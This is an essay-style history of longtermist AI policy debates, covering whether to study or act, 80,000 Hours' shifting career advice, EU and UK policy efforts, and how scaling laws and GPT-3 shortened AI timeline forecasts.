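A small model makes it possible to weigh the benefit of learning against the risk of losing the chance to act. The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. A policy has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 units of harm. An advocate who gets it adopted now can expect

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 units.

The advocate could instead wait and study the policy. Let *q* be the probability that the advocate can still act when the study is finished. If the study shows for certain whether the policy is good or harmful, the advocate goes ahead only in the 60% of cases where it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 × *q*, or 60*q*. This is more than the 28 from acting now when *q* is above about 0.47, so waiting is better even with a 53% chance of losing the opportunity.

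Now suppose the study reveals the answer only a quarter of the time and otherwise teaches nothing. In the uninformative cases the advocate still faces the original odds and, if the chance remains, acts on them for an expected 28 units. Waiting is worth

(0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 28) × *q* = 36*q*,

and it wins only when *q* is above 0.78.

| Chance that waiting reveals the sign | Value of waiting | Waiting wins when *q* is above |
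|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60*q* | 0.47 |
| 50% | 44*q* | 0.64 |
| 25% | 36*q* | 0.78 |
| 10% | 31.2*q* | 0.90 |
| 0% | 28*q* | never |

The example assumes that waiting does not reduce the benefit and that an advocate who discovers that a policy is harmful will drop it. Both assumptions make waiting look better than it might be. If the delay cut the benefit from 100 units to 80, the threshold under perfect learning would rise from 0.47 to 0.58. And an organisation that has spent years preparing to promote a policy may not drop it so readily.

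The example also assumes that a harmful law does its full damage. If the government would repeal it after half the damage, acting now would be worth 44 units, and even an advocate who was certain to learn the answer should wait only if *q* was above 0.73. This illustrates Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions. Lock-in has the opposite effect because it makes a mistake more harmful, which makes learning first more valuable.

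With these stakes, a policy with less than a 44% chance of being good does more harm than good on average. An advocate who is that pessimistic about a policy loses nothing by holding back, and any chance of learning more is a reason to keep studying it, however soon the opportunity to act will pass. Some of those who advised waiting may have thought that most AI laws fell below this threshold. The grant in Muehlhauser's footnote was above it, since it was twice as likely to help as to harm.

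The advice of 2016 to 2021 was partly an attempt to raise both probabilities. Strategy research was meant to make it more likely that longtermists would learn which policies were good, and sending people into government was meant to preserve the chance to act on what they learned. Waiting is better than acting at once only if both probabilities are high enough. With perfect learning and a 40% chance that the window stays open, waiting is worth 24 units, compared with 28 for acting at once. If the window is certain to stay open but there is nothing to learn, waiting is worth 28 units, the same as acting at once.

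## Who disagreed with waiting, and who did not wait?

Within the month, Flynn's "wide consensus" was criticized by Klevanoff, the reader who used path dependence to argue against waiting. Klevanoff agreed with most of Flynn's essay and was not calling for immediate action, but disagreed about how much certainty to demand. Klevanoff argued that many questions in AI strategy have no clean solution, so advisers would have low confidence in most of their recommendations however long they studied them. At some point, the downsides of more study would outweigh the benefits.

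Klevanoff also thought that delay can do as much harm as a mediocre policy. People went on dying, for example, until governments adopted sanitary standards. The comparison doesn't fit AI very well, because in 2017 the catastrophe longtermists feared was still hypothetical, and by starting late they would mostly lose influence. Klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of Washington, expected this to happen soon. "Inaction on the part of AI strategists will not mean an absence of policy," Klevanoff wrote. The Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, already had an AI programme and was hiring.

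Flynn had advised against even proposing concrete policies too early. Klevanoff replied that a public proposal gets other people working on it, and that supporters and critics have time to improve it because research rarely becomes policy right away. This is a better argument for publishing ideas than for lobbying, since lobbyists try to shorten the time between proposal and policy.

Another reader suggested a middle course. Politicians were preparing for "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, and for the job losses it might cause, but they gave little thought to general AI because it seemed more than 20 years away. People who cared about general AI could help politicians prepare for narrow AI, earn a reputation, and be in place when the strategy researchers finally had something to recommend.

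### Hard, or only neglected?

The argument resumed in July 2021, when Muehlhauser (2021) reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that the search for good intermediate goals had achieved little. The next day Sam Hilton, under the username weeatquince, replied that hardly anyone had been searching. Hilton had spent two years supporting a group in the UK Parliament that advocated for future generations.

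Hilton looked for the usual signs of such work, including lists of possible goals, scenario plans and tabletop exercises, and found very little. People at GovAI, CSET and other organisations had repeatedly said that this kind of policy research was not happening. Hilton also found it fairly easy to do. Starting from the goal that people with power over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions in a crunch time, one could conclude that armed forces should have clear lines of responsibility when they buy AI software, and that any regulation should be led by experts and specify outcomes.

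Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. But over the years people had done a fair amount of it privately, and it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. People did not agree even on Hilton's modest goal of better-informed government, though some doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

This answer weakens Hilton's claim that the work was easy, because finding a goal that seems good to oneself is much easier than persuading sceptics. But since the earlier attempts were private, a newcomer could not build on them or tell whether the arguments had been poor or the audience stubborn. Hilton asked for more of the work to be made public.

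### Musk and the governors

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called for regulation two months before Flynn's essay appeared. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that he wanted swift and decisive government intervention to oversee AI's development. Musk argued that AI was a rare case where governments should be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive" (quoted in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*).

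The governor of Nevada asked Elon Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. Musk answered that he kept sounding the alarm, but that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people.

The publicity was close to what Karnofsky had feared. It featured killer robots and drew criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, as Fortune (2017) reported. By early August Musk sounded more pragmatic. Neither Congress nor the states put AI development under general oversight in the next few years, so the publicity did little for Musk's cause. The episode is also some evidence that a famous person's alarm is not enough to produce premature regulation.

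### A ban on autonomous weapons

In August 2017, Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack people without a human decision. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian told effective altruists to put no effort into the campaign for a ban. He also objected that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of technology, was spending its time collecting and publishing statements against such weapons.

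The institute wanted governments to prohibit physical weapons that autonomously kill people. It was less worried about weapons aimed at vehicles and installations, and it knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit automated defences on ships. It eventually answered its doubters in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which argued partly that such weapons could make mass killing cheap. A small armed drone might soon cost $100 to make. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and an attacker could kill 100,000 people for $40 million. Developing such a weapon would also cost far less than developing a nuclear one.

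The institute also called the campaign a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence both involve rival states, secrecy and a temptation to race, and the institutions needed to handle them are unlikely to appear quickly. Autonomous weapons had little public support, and most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, so the institute saw them as the easiest chance for military powers to practise cooperation. It expected to learn, by acting, part of the strategic picture that Flynn wanted to see first.

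One reader of the post objected that the institute assumed some good law existed. The reader thought that people have generally been far too eager to solve problems by legislation, and that the institute had not shown that another law would work or do more good than harm.

UN talks had failed to agree on a ban on autonomous weapons by December 2021, according to Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021). Such weapons may by then have killed people for the first time, in Libya's civil war. The feared hostility from AI researchers did not follow, because most of them agreed with the campaign on this subject. Without a treaty, the campaign provided no evidence on whether a bad one would have been hard to undo. The result was discouraging for the dry-run argument, because if this was the easiest case for cooperation between military powers, harder cases will presumably go worse.

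### General-purpose AI in the European Union

The Future of Life Institute had a better chance to influence policy in Brussels because the European Commission was already writing a law. Before the Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021, the institute had sent comments on an earlier policy paper and published an open letter from leading European AI researchers. It then objected that the draft left out general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. The draft was built around each system's intended purpose, such as spotting skin cancer in photographs, but general-purpose systems can do many things their makers never planned.

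Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations between member governments, added an article about general-purpose AI systems. A participant in a forum discussion, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called the article a "double-edged sword". On its own, it weakened the Act because companies could avoid checks on the systems that most needed them. But it also gave legislators a place to put duties that would apply only to general-purpose systems, without burdening the makers of low-risk AI.

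By May 2022 the institute had drafted such duties, article by article, in Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Developers would have to:

- meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other requirements for high-risk AI as far as possible;
- assess how people might foreseeably misuse the system, and keep checking for new risks;
- give safety information to the companies building on it;
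- register it in an EU database;
- have an outside body assess it before it went on the market.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) had covered more subjects, including whistleblowers, manipulation and conflicts of interest.

The institute hardly mentioned catastrophe when it argued for these amendments. It wrote about anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and the burden on small European firms, which would otherwise have to make an American company's model comply with the law. A flaw in one such model could spread to hundreds of products. The institute did hint at longtermists' other reasons for wanting the rule when Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, hoped that it would encourage a culture of safety as the systems grew more powerful.

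That month France, which had taken over the chair, proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act, shortly after the institute had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. Jones accurately presented the French move as support for a position the institute had held since the first draft, but the timing doesn't show that the institute caused it. Several governments and parliamentary committees had been making their own suggestions, and a German member of the European Parliament had already proposed a version of the institute's definition.

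Campaigners from outside the safety community did not wait to call for AI regulation. In October 2022, ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on the developers of general-purpose AI in a letter that the Future of Life Institute published (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Researchers at the AI Now Institute and elsewhere, many of them better known for work on discrimination and corporate power, later made a similar demand with more than 50 other signatories.

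There was also less reason here to fear that rules would drive development abroad. By the institute's account, almost all the developers were already in the United States or China, and the duties would apply to whatever they sold in Europe, so a company could avoid the duties only by giving up European customers. But the Act was still under negotiation at the end of 2022, and no one could yet know whether its mistakes would be hard to correct.

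### Future generations in the UK Parliament

British politicians heard from longtermists on subjects broader than AI. Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Such groups bring together interested members of both houses and have no formal powers or public money. This one gained paid staff in 2019. It cost about £63,500 in the 13 months to June 2021, when it had 108 members, according to *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021).

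The group supported a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which would, among other things, have made each new government publish a risk assessment covering the next 25 years. The government said it could not support an early draft "as it stands". The staff had more success influencing how the state handles extreme risks. The House of Lords agreed to hold a year-long inquiry into the subject, and in March 2021 the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment, probably in response to a paper by Hilton and a colleague.

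This record shows no backlash. Members of Parliament from eight parties met young supporters of the bill, and one of its sponsors was a Conservative. But the requests were mild and barely involved AI. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists large language models and autonomous weapons as themes the group would like to explore. The group's friendly reception is therefore weak evidence of how Parliament would have treated a bill to license AI companies.

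The gains were also small. weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, found incremental improvements in how Britain assesses risk. A Scottish commissioner for future generations had looked likely in 2021, but Hilton now thought it somewhat unlikely, and suspected that more specific requests would have achieved more. That suspicion is in tension with the 2021 comment, which had offered general improvements to government as the goals that everyone could agree on.

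Other researchers sent written evidence to parliamentary inquiries, including one on robotics and AI in 2016. A commenter on a much later forum post, *At this point, we need an 80k page*, suspects that these submissions helped make the risk of human extinction a normal subject in British policy. This is a sympathiser's guess, but it is plausible. Submitting evidence was also among the least risky ways to take part, because the committee had already chosen the subject.

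### If they stayed out, who would decide?

The parliamentary group constantly struggled for money, and in August 2022 Hilton raised the problem publicly in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022). Hilton complained that the fund, which makes grants to effective altruists, almost never paid for new projects to influence policy and had turned down at least five applicants who looked competent. Some applicants said they had heard that their project might succeed and then be hard to shut down, which is the fear of lock-in applied to an organisation instead of a law.

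The fund's head, who posted as abergal, confirmed much of this and defended it. She set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers than for policy research, and could think of three such grants in the past year. She argued that a project might promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, give officials a poor impression of everyone who cared about the long-term future, or take up the space that a better project would need. She added that in AI "we don't have very good concrete asks for policymakers". Muehlhauser broadly agreed.

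Another commenter, Ian David Moss, thought that funders overrated these dangers. He argued that lobbyists, officials and think tanks already crowd every important area of policy, so a bad idea has to get past many people who want something else. He also pointed out that Flynn had just run for Congress as a Democrat, with money from two of the party's largest donors, and longtermism had not become a partisan issue. Moss acknowledged that Flynn lost in the primary, so the test was incomplete. Moss mainly complained that funders almost never assessed the risk of not acting, which was that somebody else would get policymakers' attention if longtermists did not seek it.

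Moss's points partly conflict. If a field is so crowded that one more group can do little harm, that group can probably do little good either, and its absence will not matter much. The argument for taking part is stronger when a government is about to make a decision and few people are paying attention to the detail in question.

Flynn and Klevanoff could therefore both have been right, but about different governments. The European Commission was going to propose an AI law whatever longtermists did, and its first draft left out the systems that worried them most. Anyone who stayed out of the debate in Brussels left the wording to other people. The American governors who listened to Musk in 2017 were not considering such a law, and would most likely have continued without one if he had said nothing.

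## How did 80,000 Hours change its career advice on AI policy?

Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has advised readers on which degrees to take and which jobs to apply for in AI policy, so it could not leave disagreements about timing unresolved, as people on a forum could. It edits old pages in place, so a page first published in 2017 or 2019 may contain sentences written years later. Readers can date some of these passages from what they mention.

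### Research before advocacy

Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017) gave three reasons to do AI policy research quickly. Governments might need a long time to implement solutions. Some questions were easier to settle while AI was weak and fewer people had a stake in the answer. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so a sudden advance was possible. The second reason is a form of the lock-in argument. Flynn also thought that positions harden early, but concluded that people should be slow to recommend laws.

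Brundage listed four kinds of role: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting others. Brundage thought research on strategy and workable solutions was probably worth more than advocacy at the time, "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". Advocacy might become critical later, if the best solution needed support from many different parties. Brundage did not expect carrying out long-term policy, as opposed to researching it, to become especially important for years.

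Brundage therefore advised readers with research experience to do research. Those without clear credentials could spend the next few years building career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would help them have more impact later. For example, they could work on policy for driverless cars or drones, then move to more advanced AI once they knew how policy was made. Brundage gave would-be advocates little help, referring them to an 80,000 Hours profile on promoting effective altruism.

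The guide also warned that careless advocates could encourage an arms race, and that poor or sensational analysis could discredit the field.

These quotations come from a copy with later edits, such as the addition of a 2022 forum post to the reading list, so the wording may differ from what readers saw in 2017.

### How careful people do damage

In October 2018, 80,000 Hours extended this warning to all its recommended careers in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018). Wiblin and Lempel argued that good intentions do not prevent accidental harm. The charity acknowledged that its own advice to seek influence and work on important, neglected problems increased the danger, because a setback to an important cause is worse, a newcomer to a neglected field has more effect on its direction, and an influential person's mistakes matter more.

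80,000 Hours wrote in *New article* (2018) that the first people in a field have a disproportionate influence on its reputation and on whether others join. They also make many early decisions that may be hard to undo. This applied to AI policy more than to almost any other career on the charity's list.

All of this applies equally to good decisions, so the argument supports acting carefully more than it supports waiting. 80,000 Hours was still referring readers to the article in 2026, in its advice to professional advocates.

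### Posts in the US government

In 2019, 80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist on AI policy careers and announced a long article about working for the US government. The research included conversations with three senior officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, and three congressional staffers.

In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours advised thoughtful Americans to build expertise that might take them into senior posts. It estimated that about 200 people should try, because at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI and a typical entrant had perhaps a 10% chance of reaching a senior post.

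To show that one official can matter, the charity also divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at each level. This came to $425 million a year for each of 4,000 political appointees, which is a very rough upper bound because the same dollar is counted again for everyone in the chain of command. The calculation also mixes the page's two dates. The text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, which would come to $300 million per appointee, but the published result matches the $1.7 trillion that a footnote gives for 2022.

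The surviving copy is the July 2023 revision, so its most interesting argument could date from then or from the original version. It advised readers choosing a subject to look for the area of AI policy most likely to contain path dependencies that would matter for advanced AI. Officials could do a great deal of good by spotting a policy trap before it became obvious, since by then it was often too late to avoid. The argument treated lock-in, previously a reason to stay out of policymaking, as a reason to take part.

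Federal employees told the charity that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things. More often, they thought, they had stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. Stopping bad policies suits someone who doesn't know which laws would help, since it is easier to recognise a blunder than to design a good law. The evidence is thin, though, because the charity could not check the employees' accounts of their influence, and officials who block a policy seldom find out whether it would have been as bad as they thought.

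80,000 Hours acknowledged that most people on this path would probably achieve little. To have a large effect, they would have to be in the right office at the right time. AI development would have to include moments when a decision could set its later course, and coordinating companies and countries would have to be possible, but not so easy that it would happen without deliberate effort. The charity recommended the path because it offered a small chance of a very large effect.

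The article's acknowledgements list Muehlhauser, Flynn, Dafoe and Garfinkel, among many others, so the charity's agreement with the funder and the Oxford researchers adds little independent evidence that they were right.

### Still no specific proposals in 2021

In autumn 2021 80,000 Hours published a shorter review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Todd divided the work into research and implementation, with no category for advocacy. He wrote that new entrants would spend their first few years learning about the issues and about government, meeting people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". He also said it was easy to make things worse by accident, and gave the unilateralist's curse as an example.

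Four years after Flynn's essay, Todd wrote that nobody had formalised the key questions and that the field still needed what Flynn had called disentanglement research before other researchers could make progress. Perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety, but only a handful worked on strategy or policy with a long-term view. Until shortly before then, researchers had no chance of a post unless they could fairly quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Government and other policy jobs, by contrast, could absorb hundreds of people.

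A reader in 2021 thus had roughly the same instructions as a reader in 2017, with more places to carry them out.

### Advocacy becomes a career in 2023

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, 80,000 Hours replaced Todd's review with a new one by Cody Fenwick, who later read a version aloud for the podcast episode *AI governance and policy* (2024). The charity now listed six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination.

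The aims had also changed. One was to slow the development and release of new systems if progress was likely to outpace people's ability to keep them safe. 80,000 Hours thought it might at some point be best to slow or even halt the development of more powerful models, and that advocates could demand this of companies or governments. In 2021 Muehlhauser had reported that experienced people disagreed about whether slower progress would help at all, and 80,000 Hours did not claim to have settled the question.

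It also discussed who should do the lobbying. AI companies might understand the technology and its risks far better than anyone else, which was a reason to lobby from inside the industry. But their commercial interests might make them unreliable, in which case advocates would do better to work for independent organisations that could oppose the companies. Someone with strong ties to a company might struggle even to conclude that it should slow down.

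The charity did little to apply this last point. When it revised the US article a month later, it still recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. The charity had edited this advice since 2019, as the list of employers includes Anthropic, which did not exist then.

Small changes in the revised article also show the new mood. The 2019 summary described jobs that "may one day allow" people to deal with the most important policy questions. By July 2023 the words "one day" were gone. The opening sentence now mentioned "potentially catastrophic risks" as well as long-term effects, and the subjects worth working on now included a licensing regime.

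80,000 Hours also made its warnings longer. It said that publicity for a cause can set off a backlash, that some rhetoric alienates people or polarises opinion, and that an advocate who spreads a mistaken message can discredit other advocates. It told readers to consult people who might disagree with them about tactics, and to learn the subject deeply before talking about it in public.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours ranked advocacy below research because there were few good proposals to promote. In June 2023 it still thought that few concrete, public proposals were ready for adoption. It saw a list of possible policies by Muehlhauser and a survey of experts as signs that parts of the field might be converging, but wrote that "there's no roadmap here". Public attention therefore explains advocacy's rise better than the arrival of good proposals does. 80,000 Hours expected growing interest in AI to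 create openings for political action, and told readers to start preparing for them. It knew of few advocacy jobs at the time, because there was not yet a large public movement to join.

### Governance takes first place

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths, and technical safety research dropped to second. It gave many reasons, several of them about demand for people. It said the number of jobs was growing especially fast, governments seemed readier to act than a few years earlier, and many people with strong technical records were choosing governance because they thought they could do more there. It also said technical knowledge had become more useful in policy, for example in testing models for dangerous abilities or writing rules about computing power.

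Other reasons concerned what technical research could not do alone. Even if researchers found a way to make AI systems do what people intend, companies would probably not use it consistently unless rules required them to. People might also misuse a system that worked perfectly. If competition kept speeding up AI development, governments and companies might have to deliberately give safety researchers more time.

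The charity also saw clear efforts by the industry to resist policies that would reduce risk, so it was "plausible that more work is needed to advocate for sensible approaches". By 2024 the hostility of AI companies was a reason for more advocacy, whereas in 2016 the expected hostility of AI researchers had been a reason to avoid talk of regulation. The two arguments are compatible because Open Philanthropy had wanted to avoid creating opponents, and staying silent could no longer prevent opposition that was already organised.

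In the same update, the charity promoted an interview with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for an advocacy group that had worked on a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's decision. The host put a series of objections to Calvin, and the charity did not tell readers to support the bill. But three years after advising newcomers against pushing for a specific proposal, it was promoting an interview in which a professional advocate argued for one.

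In the new ranking, "AI governance" covered research, civil service jobs and jobs inside companies as well as advocacy, so the ranking did not imply that lobbying is better than laboratory work. The list had the same order in September 2025, and 80,000 Hours describes it as a rough ranking of expected impact for someone equally suited to every path. It adds that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path will often be better than most jobs in a higher one.

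### Separate advice for advocates

During 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed the whole organisation's work to AI. It said that most of the very best ways to have an impact now involved helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. According to 80,000 Hours, Bowerman, who was the policy specialist in 2019, had become chief executive by then.

In May 2026, 80,000 Hours published *AI safety advocacy*, a full review of advocacy careers. It listed seven organisations that readers could apply to, several of which worked on state or federal legislation. The charity argued that lawmakers were still forming their views, that neither American party owned the issue, and that the field had attracted too many researchers and not enough people who could persuade. One expert told the charity, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." In a survey, AI safety leaders rated advocacy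 as the part of the field with the fewest resources relative to its importance.

The review's main example is from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that Calvin had defended and, a year later, signed a weaker one that covered only the largest companies and did not require outside audits. The charity credits much of the second bill's speed to the coalition and policy work left over from the first. Freitas-Groff had noticed the same pattern in Congress. This is encouraging for would-be advocates, because work on a defeated bill may still be useful, but it is weaker evidence about whether a bad law would be easy to remove.

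Even so, the charity rates advocacy only "Sometimes recommended", for people especially well suited to it. Jobs are scarce, and results are hard to measure because a dozen things can kill a bill, and when one passes, several groups may claim credit. One badly run meeting with a lawmaker's staff might also make it harder for other groups to get meetings.

80,000 Hours gives work inside the federal government the higher rating of "Recommended". Its *AI policy in the US government*, as it stood in October 2026, argues that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly addressed prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued until 2022. An AI law might likewise address a danger that is no longer the main one.

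80,000 Hours had also begun to recommend electoral politics, which none of its earlier AI policy guides had treated as a main path. Its *US electoral politics* (2026) calls campaign work and running for office a great option for many people, partly because whoever holds power will affect the risks from AI.

| Version | Main advice | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Brundage's guide | Research strategy and solutions, or gain experience | One of four roles, but worth less than research for now |
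| 2019, US article | Build expertise for senior government posts | Little attention |
| 2021, Todd's review | Spend the first few years learning, networking and researching | No category; don't push a specific proposal yet |
| June 2023, Fenwick's review | Build career capital for any of six kinds of work | One of the six; few jobs, and it can backfire |
| August 2024, new ranking | Governance first, technical safety second | Industry resistance may call for more of it |
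| 2026, separate reviews | Government, research, advocacy or elections, depending on fit | Its own review, "Sometimes recommended" |

### New jobs, old warnings

The growth in the number of jobs is the easiest change to verify. Brundage's list of places that did long-term policy research, which he called nearly comprehensive, has eight entries even in its updated form. By 2024, 80,000 Hours had far more openings to advertise. Because it could only recommend jobs that existed, some of the change in its advice would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about the dangers of early policy.

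Concrete policy ideas came later. By August 2024, 80,000 Hours described a field with "lots of concrete ideas", such as safety standards, liability rules and a requirement that companies make a documented case that a model is safe before releasing it. Advocates can ask for these policies, but the charity called them approaches under debate, and having more options doesn't show that any of them would do more good than harm.

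80,000 Hours has also reversed the order of research and action, at least partly. In 2017 Brundage wanted good proposals before much promotion. In its 2026 review, *AI policy and strategy research*, the charity writes that people need to start working on policies "even before we know what those risks will be". It cites CSET, which began studying export controls and data protection in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and had experts ready when the government wanted them. CSET's success supports early research, which nobody in this history opposed. It also supports the old advice to prepare and wait for an opening, at least for people who started in 2019.

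The advice still includes preparation, but the recommended time has shrunk. Brundage and Todd both suggested that people without clear credentials might take a few years. In 2026, 80,000 Hours suggested that would-be advocates without experience consider about one year in a job such as legislative staffing or public relations. *The US AI policy landscape*, a later guide that 80,000 Hours recommends, still advises beginners to value contacts and general policy skills above a job title with "AI" in it. But it advises readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to work on AI sooner, perhaps as congressional staff, because those jobs often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion.

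That exception may now apply to a large share of the charity's readers. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, a podcast description from spring 2026, warns that the window for influencing the future could be closing fast. Someone who believed this and then took a three-year law degree would be following the general advice but ignoring the reason for the exception. Todd answers that people have different amounts of influence at different career stages, so a new graduate and a senior official should time their efforts differently.

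The charity also still warns about accidental harm, and its warning about lock-in is as plain as any from 2017. In its current advice on government work, it says that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. It adds that officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, suggest that the risks are under control when they are not, or suppress technology that would have been very beneficial. In the advocacy review, however, the charity also warns that too much caution can lead people to play down a serious danger or miss an opportunity.

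80,000 Hours doesn't tell advocates which laws to seek. In a footnote to the advocacy review, it says that choosing exact policies is beyond its scope, that experts disagree about the best ones, and that well-intentioned policy can backfire. Flynn had wanted the field to settle such questions before most people acted on them, but 80,000 Hours now leaves them to its readers and their employers.

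## How did GPT-3 and its successors shorten timelines, and did that settle the matter?

By 2026, advice about how long to prepare depended on timelines, the field's word for estimates of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. But shorter timelines do not explain the whole change of advice. Timelines did shorten a great deal, but much of the shift came after 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, and the people who shortened theirs did not immediately start asking for laws.

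### Better models for more money

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computing power, provided that a shortage of the other two did not hold the model back. For computing power the curve was

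L = (k / C)^0.050,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training and *k* is a constant. Multiplying *C* by ten therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

Forecasters cared about these curves because they were so regular, even though ten times the computing power cut the loss by only 11%. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network hardly mattered, and they saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they knew it had to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also treats such curves as fits to a limited range and not as universal laws. Still, a company with enough money could apparently get a better model without a new idea.

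Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) then tried this on a much larger scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The researchers compared it with seven smaller versions and found that the loss barely departed from the curve through another hundredfold increase in computing power.

GPT-3's test results mattered more than its lower loss, because loss alone doesn't show what a model can do. Until then, researchers had usually retrained a language model on thousands of examples for each task. GPT-3 could often do a task with a few dozen examples supplied along with the question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64% right with no examples and 71% with many, which beat systems that other researchers had trained specially for the task. It scored 86% on a test of guessing the last word of a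 passage, up from a previous best of 68%. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on that test to argue that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

GPT-3 still did badly at some tasks. It struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another. On a second set of factual questions, it scored 30%, compared with 44.5% for a system that could look things up. A bug had also left some test material in the training data, although Brown and colleagues thought this had inflated only a few results.

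In the summer of 2020, forecasters had good evidence that larger models would predict text better, and some evidence that they would be more useful. But the scaling curves did not show how large a model would have to be to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so forecasters had to guess that size separately to estimate a date.

### From "at least 10%" to a median of 2040

Karnofsky had no such curves in 2016, when he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In the best survey he could find, the median expert gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2024, but Karnofsky suspected most of the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three fairly junior AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the main kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked. The list didn't look especially long,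 and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted the three were close friends and not a representative sample. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 1% or more.

Open Philanthropy then tried to investigate more thoroughly. Its research team had planned to study several questions about AI risk, but Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that the work went slowly, so the team dropped every question except whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. An answer would help the funder decide how much to spend on AI, but not which laws would help.

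The best-known result was Ajeya Cotra's draft report of September 2020, usually called "Bio Anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using several biological comparisons. These included the computing power of the human brain and, far larger, the computation in all animal brains over evolution. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, company spending would rise and training methods would become more efficient. Her forecast was the date when someone could afford a training run of the required size.

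In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that this date was a proxy, since transformative AI might come earlier by some other route, or later because nobody had yet built the model that had become affordable. Epoch AI, a research group that compared several such forecasts, lists the report's median as 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 78% by 2100.

Cotra put the probability at about 15% by 2036, the year in Karnofsky's estimate. That is compatible with his figure of "at least" 10%, even though GPT-3 had come out while she was finishing the report. Open Philanthropy also published a forecast by another of its researchers, Tom Davidson, who set aside most of the detail about current AI and reasoned from how often comparable research efforts had succeeded. Epoch AI puts the median from that method after 2100.

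The larger shift came in August 2022, when Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability for 2036, to 35%. She gave most weight to a change in her view of what a transformative model would have to do. She had previously imagined that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science, but she now thought that automating most AI research might be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly build the rest. She had also underestimated by nearly ten times how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The models released since GPT-3 mattered less. Deep learning could have stalled in those two years but had not, which made her modestly more confident, and progress on some tests had been faster than forecasters expected.

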